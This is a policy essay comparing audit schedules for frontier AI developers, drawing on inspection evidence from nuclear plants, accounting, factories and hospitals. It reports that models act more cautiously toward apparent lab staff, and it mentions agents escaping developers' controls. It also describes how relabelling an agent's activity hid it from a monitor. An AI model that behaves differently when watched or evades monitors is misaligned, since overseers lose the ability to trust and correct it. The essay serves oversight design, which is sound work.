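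Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Some of them had seen signs of the leak, such as deposits of boric acid, without recognising what they meant.

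Unlike nuclear plants, AI models may behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported this in August 2026. The effect was small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees, Krywko reports. A resident who tests a model through an ordinary staff account might therefore see better behaviour than customers do. Residents could reduce this risk by also testing through customer accounts and reading records of real use.

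The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Auditor hired by the developer | Visiting government inspectors | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | Low, apart from oversight | Medium, and rises with each visit | High, unless developers pay fees |
| Expertise | Firms can pay market salaries | Limited by public pay | Limited by public pay, but residents learn the company |
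| Access | Depends partly on the contract | Strong if the law compels it | Strongest, including to staff |
| What the developer can predict | Date and much of the scope | Possibly neither | Presence, but not each day's checks |
| Main threat to independence | Hope of another contract | Jobs in the industry | Friendship with staff, and jobs in the industry |

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) rank some of these options for one part of the problem, protecting models from theft and misuse. They drew on seven American compliance regimes and interviews with experts. They rate standards enforced by government inspections highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the greatest burden on companies. They expect industry-run certification to be the least burdensome but to achieve less, because companies could choose not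 to take part. These ratings are judgements, since no country has yet tried the options on AI developers.

The arrangements can also work together. A resident could check every week that safeguards are running, and call in a specialist team when something looks wrong. The specialists would then spend their time on in-depth examinations, and a small public body could cover more developers.

### Who inspects the auditors

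Someone has to check that the auditors do their work properly. American accounting firms largely reviewed each other's work until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded the next year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Every year, the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

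The board's inspectors re-examine the evidence behind some of a firm's finished audits. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But accounting has had detailed standards for decades, while the first audits of AI developers will have hardly any.

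The inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused for years to let the board inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. Countries that refused may have had weaker auditors anyway, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

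Auditors can prepare for a known inspection, just as the companies they audit do. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect. They then improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors came. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its internal training exams.

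An overseer of AI auditors could make this harder by having auditors file a sealed copy of their working papers when they sign a report, and only then choosing which audits to re-examine. With about six audits a year, a small staff could re-examine two or three in depth. In Illinois, the overseer would need new legal powers, because the law does not require anyone to hand over the working papers.

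## Audit schedules for frontier AI developers

Because qualified auditors are scarce, regulators and developers have to choose what auditors examine and when. Researchers have proposed several widely different schedules since 2025. The most thorough version of one calls for an outside review only every 12 months, while another would keep evaluators at the company all year. Nobody has compared these schedules at real developers, so the arguments for each are mainly about how quickly an AI company changes and how much an audit costs.

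### Matching the schedule to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A training run, a release or a serious incident could trigger a separate review. Automated tools would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as security settings and the model's behaviour in use, and raise an alert when a system departs from its approved settings. Illinois, by comparison, requires a yearly audit but no extra one after a release or an incident.

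Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding list the assumptions behind it, such as the model version and its safety settings. If the developer made an important change to one of these, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it again. This would stop developers from using a clean audit of an earlier model to vouch for a newer one.

Audit findings that apply to only one model would lapse quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If the auditor finished on the day a model was released, the finding would cover the developer's newest model for about 110 days. With one audit a year, the developer would have no valid finding about its newest model for about 70 percent of the time.

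There is no agreement yet on which changes are important enough to make a finding lapse. If every change to a setting counts, a developer that adjusts its settings weekly will never have a valid finding for long, but if only a new model counts, the developer could weaken a safeguard on the old one and keep its certificate. Auditors would also depend on the developer to report many changes in advance, even though it could lose its certificate by doing so. A regulator could reduce the temptation not to report changes by treating an unreported change as a violation in itself.

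### Four levels of assurance

Audits can be frequent but shallow. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
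| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal records, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

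A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments were made soon.

Deeper audits are harder to repeat often. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer audited every quarter would hardly finish one audit before the next began.

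Unannounced inspections appear only in AAL-4, alongside measures such as destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering. Auditors at that level have to catch a company that is trying to deceive them, and their work might be used to verify an agreement between countries. But much simpler surprise checks are already possible. An AAL-2 auditor receives samples of training and testing logs, and could choose which dates to sample without telling the developer in advance.

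### Yearly reviews and internal audits

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss how an outside firm could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each part of the review. The comprehensive version has more expert reviewers and more access to evidence than the ambitious one, but both take place every 12 months. They think the benefit of more frequent reviews may not be worth the extra cost to the company.

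They warn that scheduled reviews may lead to window dressing, which they call "review-time behavior". Tying reviews to releases could make this behavior useful, since extra care matters most when a company is about to release a model. But the review could delay the release, which developers would resist, and problems could develop unnoticed during a long gap between releases.

Gomez and colleagues consider internal audits, which a company's own audit department organises and reports on to the board. In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits an AI developer's governance and its more stable systems. They would selectively audit the riskiest, fastest-changing areas every three or six months, for example after a serious incident. For a sudden problem, they suggest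 a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance. If a developer makes a major release every 110 days, a rapid review could take up to about half the time between releases.

Frequent audits also take up engineers' time. Those who maintain a safeguard have to find records, explain them to auditors and fix the problems auditors find. If the same few people have to do this every quarter, they have less time for the safeguard itself. Collecting logs automatically would reduce that burden, but someone has to build the tools, check that they work and protect the data.

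An internal audit department can start work sooner than an outside firm because it already has access and knows the company. Brundage and colleagues don't consider an internal department independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own. It could still find mistakes between external audits.

Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, or more often if AI progress speeds up, and to certify each year that they have followed their safety frameworks. Independent evaluators would review the latest risk report, and a government agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The proposal specifies no interval for engaging an evaluator beyond "regularly", which is even less precise than "annually" in the Illinois Act.

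### Evaluators who stay all year

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work at each developer continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Between periodic reviews, a developer can start using a new model internally, give its AI agents more tools or change how it monitors them. Embedded evaluators can examine these changes as they happen. Where there are too few evaluators, the paper accepts periodic reviews, with follow-up after important events, as a temporary arrangement.

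Homewood and colleagues probably reached a different answer partly because they were considering a developer's compliance with its whole framework, which may change little in a few months. Charnock and colleagues were considering the permissions of a developer's internal AI agents, which can change in a day. They were also writing after several incidents in which agents escaped their developers' controls, including the attack on Hugging Face.

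Two short visits in 2026 tested parts of this approach. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but needed six, and even then they couldn't question the model involved. These visits show that evaluators can find problems on site, but not how much more they would find by staying all year.

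Anthropic and OpenAI have begun longer arrangements with outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

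### How long a fault lasts under different schedules

One way to compare audit schedules is by how long a fault would last before an audit found it. Suppose a fault begins at a random time and continues until the next audit, which always finds it. With one audit a year on a fixed date, the fault lasts six months on average.

If audits average one a year and are equally likely at any time, however recent the last one was, the average delay between the start of a fault and the next audit is 12 months. A fault is more likely to begin in a long gap between audits than in a short one, so the gap in which it begins averages 24 months, even though the average of all gaps is 12.

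A fixed yearly audit can also be combined with random checks. If there are λ random checks a year, the chance that a fault is still undiscovered after t years is

(1 − t) × e^(−λt)

for any t up to one year, when the fixed audit is certain to have found it. Adding up this chance over the year gives an average delay, in years, of

1/λ − (1 − e^(−λ))/λ²

With four random checks a year, this is 0.19 years, or about 2.3 months.

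The last column of the table assumes a deliberate lapse, in which a developer switches off a safeguard the day after an audit, turns it back on just under three months later and leaves no record. If a schedule has both kinds of audit, the lapse begins after the fixed one.

| Schedule | Average delay for a lasting fault | Faults that last over a year | Chance of catching the deliberate lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
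| One a year, fixed date | 6 months | None | 0% |
| One in each calendar year, random date | 7 months | 17% | 3% |
| One a year on average, constant hazard | 12 months | 37% | 22% |
| Four a year on average, constant hazard | 3 months | 2% | 63% |
| Fixed yearly audit plus four random checks | 2.3 months | None | 63% |

Randomly timed audits find honest mistakes later than regularly scheduled ones. An engineer who misconfigures a monitoring tool in March would have done so whenever the next audit was due, so surprise doesn't help auditors find the mistake, and irregular gaps between audits can leave it in place for years. But when audits are predictable, a manager who decides to switch the tool off can wait until the auditors have left. Random audits deter this if the sanction is large enough, as in the models of optimal timing.

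Auditing on a random date in each calendar year avoids most of the extra delay but loses nearly all of the surprise just after an audit.

The schedule that combines fixed and random dates does best partly because it includes five checks a year. Five evenly spaced checks would find a lasting fault sooner, after an average of 1.2 months, but the developer could switch off a safeguard for up to 2.4 months at a time without being caught.

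The random checks would probably be much smaller than the yearly audit. If they could reveal only half of all faults, and the rest had to wait for the yearly audit, the average delay would be about 4.1 months instead of 2.3, which is still shorter than with the yearly audit alone.

### The case for announcing an audit

Surprise audits are disruptive at a company with tight security. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may need time to vet evaluators, prepare computers for them and arrange supervision. It may also have to pull staff away from other work or even pause a large training run. Surprise audits also conflict with good security practice, because a security team should turn away strangers who arrive without warning and ask to see model weights.

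Advance notice can improve an audit by giving the developer time to find the records, reserve computing power for tests and make sure that the engineers who understand a safeguard are available. An unannounced audit mostly wastes the auditor's time if the only person who can explain a system is on holiday.

Some evidence suggests that notice also helps companies improve. *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) studied thousands of audits of factories that supply large companies. Factories improved more when auditors announced their visits, especially when the auditors were also highly trained. An earlier version (2016) reported the best results with highly trained auditors and monitoring that signalled a cooperative approach. Factory managers may be more willing to discuss problems when they expect the auditor to help them rather than catch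 them out.

The improvement was in health and safety practices, not in child labour. A factory can buy safety equipment after an auditor recommends it, while a factory that employs children illegally may already know it is breaking the rules. The researchers didn't assign notice at random, and factories with notice could also have become better at preparing for audits. The campaign group Human Rights Watch warns that announced audits increase the risk of coached workers, false records and hidden child workers.

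For an AI developer, the equivalent of missing safety equipment might be a monitoring tool that covers too few agents. The developer's engineers may welcome advice on this, and a planned visit gives them time to explain how the tool works. Advance notice is more dangerous when managers already know about a violation and want to hide it.

### A trial of surprise visits to hospitals

The most direct comparison of announced and surprise visits found little difference. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and could expect the inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came at the expected time to 11 hospitals and about three months earlier than expected to the other 12.

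The inspectors checked 113 indicators, such as whether staff followed patient safety procedures. Hospitals that had surprise visits fully met a share of indicators 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals that had announced visits, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Hospitals with announced visits fell short on only about 3.5 percent of checks. A difference of 2.5 points would mean about 70 percent more failures, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

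The hospitals also had little reason to try to look better for the inspectors. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, and Danish doctors were already complaining about the time that inspections took. Managers who knew the date may have done nothing to prepare. The trial suggests that announcing an audit does little harm when the result has no consequences. It is much weaker evidence about audits whose findings could lead to a fine or delay a release.

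Scheduled audits seem to work less well when more is at stake, as the nursing home and air monitor studies found. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* reports a sharp improvement at one hospital before its accreditation visit and an immediate drop afterwards, though some benefit remained.

As a compromise, Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for its hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to the study protocol *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Notice of 48 hours, for example, is long enough to find an important member of staff, but an AI developer could also use that time to turn a monitoring system back on.

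### What auditors can check without notice

An auditor can announce the main visit but keep parts of it secret. How much notice to give for each check depends on how quickly staff could hide a problem and how much preparation the check requires.

| Part of the audit | Notice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of past agent logs | None | The logs already exist, and staff can't tell in advance which dates matter |
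| Monitoring settings and access permissions | None | Staff can change them within minutes |
| Short interviews with staff on duty | None, or a few hours | Managers have less time to coach people |
| Simulated misconduct by an AI agent | A few senior managers know the day; the monitoring team does not | The test shows the usual response, and somebody can stop it if it causes trouble |
| Repeat of a dangerous-capability test | Weeks | The auditor needs computing power, specialists and a secure place to work |
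| Review of a release decision | Agreed before the release | The auditor needs documents and the people who made the decision |

METR's visit to Anthropic shows how the announced and unannounced parts of an audit schedule can work together. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that a monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitor. METR said some of the vulnerabilities it found would have been hard to notice without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an inspector on a one-day surprise visit might have missed them. But once an auditor knows about such a flaw, an unannounced check for whether it has returned could take minutes.

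A surprise choice of log dates helps only if staff can't delete records without leaving a gap that the auditor would notice.

Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise in a safety framework into specific controls before the review, then having the reviewer test a random set of them. For example, a promise to keep a safety assessment accurate after release could become a rule that a named employee updates it within ten days of any change to the safeguards. An auditor could check that rule on any day. Without such a rule, a dispute over what "accurate" means would take just as long to settle after a surprise visit as after an announced one.

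Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, evaluators who already have passes, computers and permissions can make surprise checks far more cheaply than visiting evaluators can. The checks remain a surprise only if the staff who supervise the evaluators don't warn the team being checked. If evaluators use company computers, the developer could also learn what they are searching for. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests.

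Surprise interviews have limits too. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. An engineer is also unlikely to criticise a manager who is in the room. Auditors could speak to several people privately, so managers can't tell who raised a problem.

### How well evidence from other industries applies

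Most of the evidence on inspections comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of similar sites. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Few companies meet both conditions, so findings about which sites to inspect matter less than findings about when to visit and what to check. A developer will also know its auditors personally and may learn their habits faster than a restaurant could learn its inspectors' habits.

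Audit schedules are difficult to test on frontier AI developers because there are so few developers. Suppose auditors visit each of six developers four times a year, check 20 controls per visit and announce a random half of the visits. They would collect 480 results a year, but results from the same visit tend to be similar. In the Danish trial, they were so similar that more than 16,000 measurements carried about as much information as 200 independent ones. With the same degree of similarity, the 480 results would carry about as much information as 155 independent ones. A year of visits might therefore reveal a large effect of surprise, but not a small one.

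AI developers also change quickly, so a fault may disappear when a new model replaces the faulty one. The delay comparison assumed that a fault lasts until an auditor finds it. If a fault lasts 110 days, a fixed yearly audit has a 30 percent chance of finding it before it disappears. Adding four random checks raises that chance to 79 percent.

Studies of nursing homes and workplaces can measure frequent harms, such as deaths and injuries, and regulators can learn from each case. An AI developer might have no serious accident for years and then cause a catastrophe. Suppose an undiscovered gap in monitoring carries a 2 percent chance of disaster each month. With one fixed audit a year, the chance of a disaster before the auditor finds the gap is about 11 percent. Adding four random checks a year lowers it to about 4 percent. Since nobody knows the real monthly risk, regulators can't work out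 from past accidents how many audits are enough.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Apollo Research, which offers such evaluations itself, says that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. An audit triggered by a public release would come too late for such risks, so an earlier event would have to trigger it, such as the first internal use of a new model. Outsiders usually can't see that event and would depend on the developer to report it.

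Unsettled standards also weaken the comparison with pollution control. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions against a legal limit, but AI auditors often have no such limit to apply. Evidence from pollution control is therefore most useful for precise duties, such as keeping a monitor switched on, while tax audits are a closer match for vague commitments.

AI developers publish nothing like the payroll and satellite data that revealed window dressing in other industries. Comparing the results of announced audits and surprise checks would provide some evidence of window dressing among AI developers. If a developer reviewed 95 percent of its monitoring alerts on time during announced audits but 70 percent during surprise checks of the same system, the announced audits would overstate its usual compliance.
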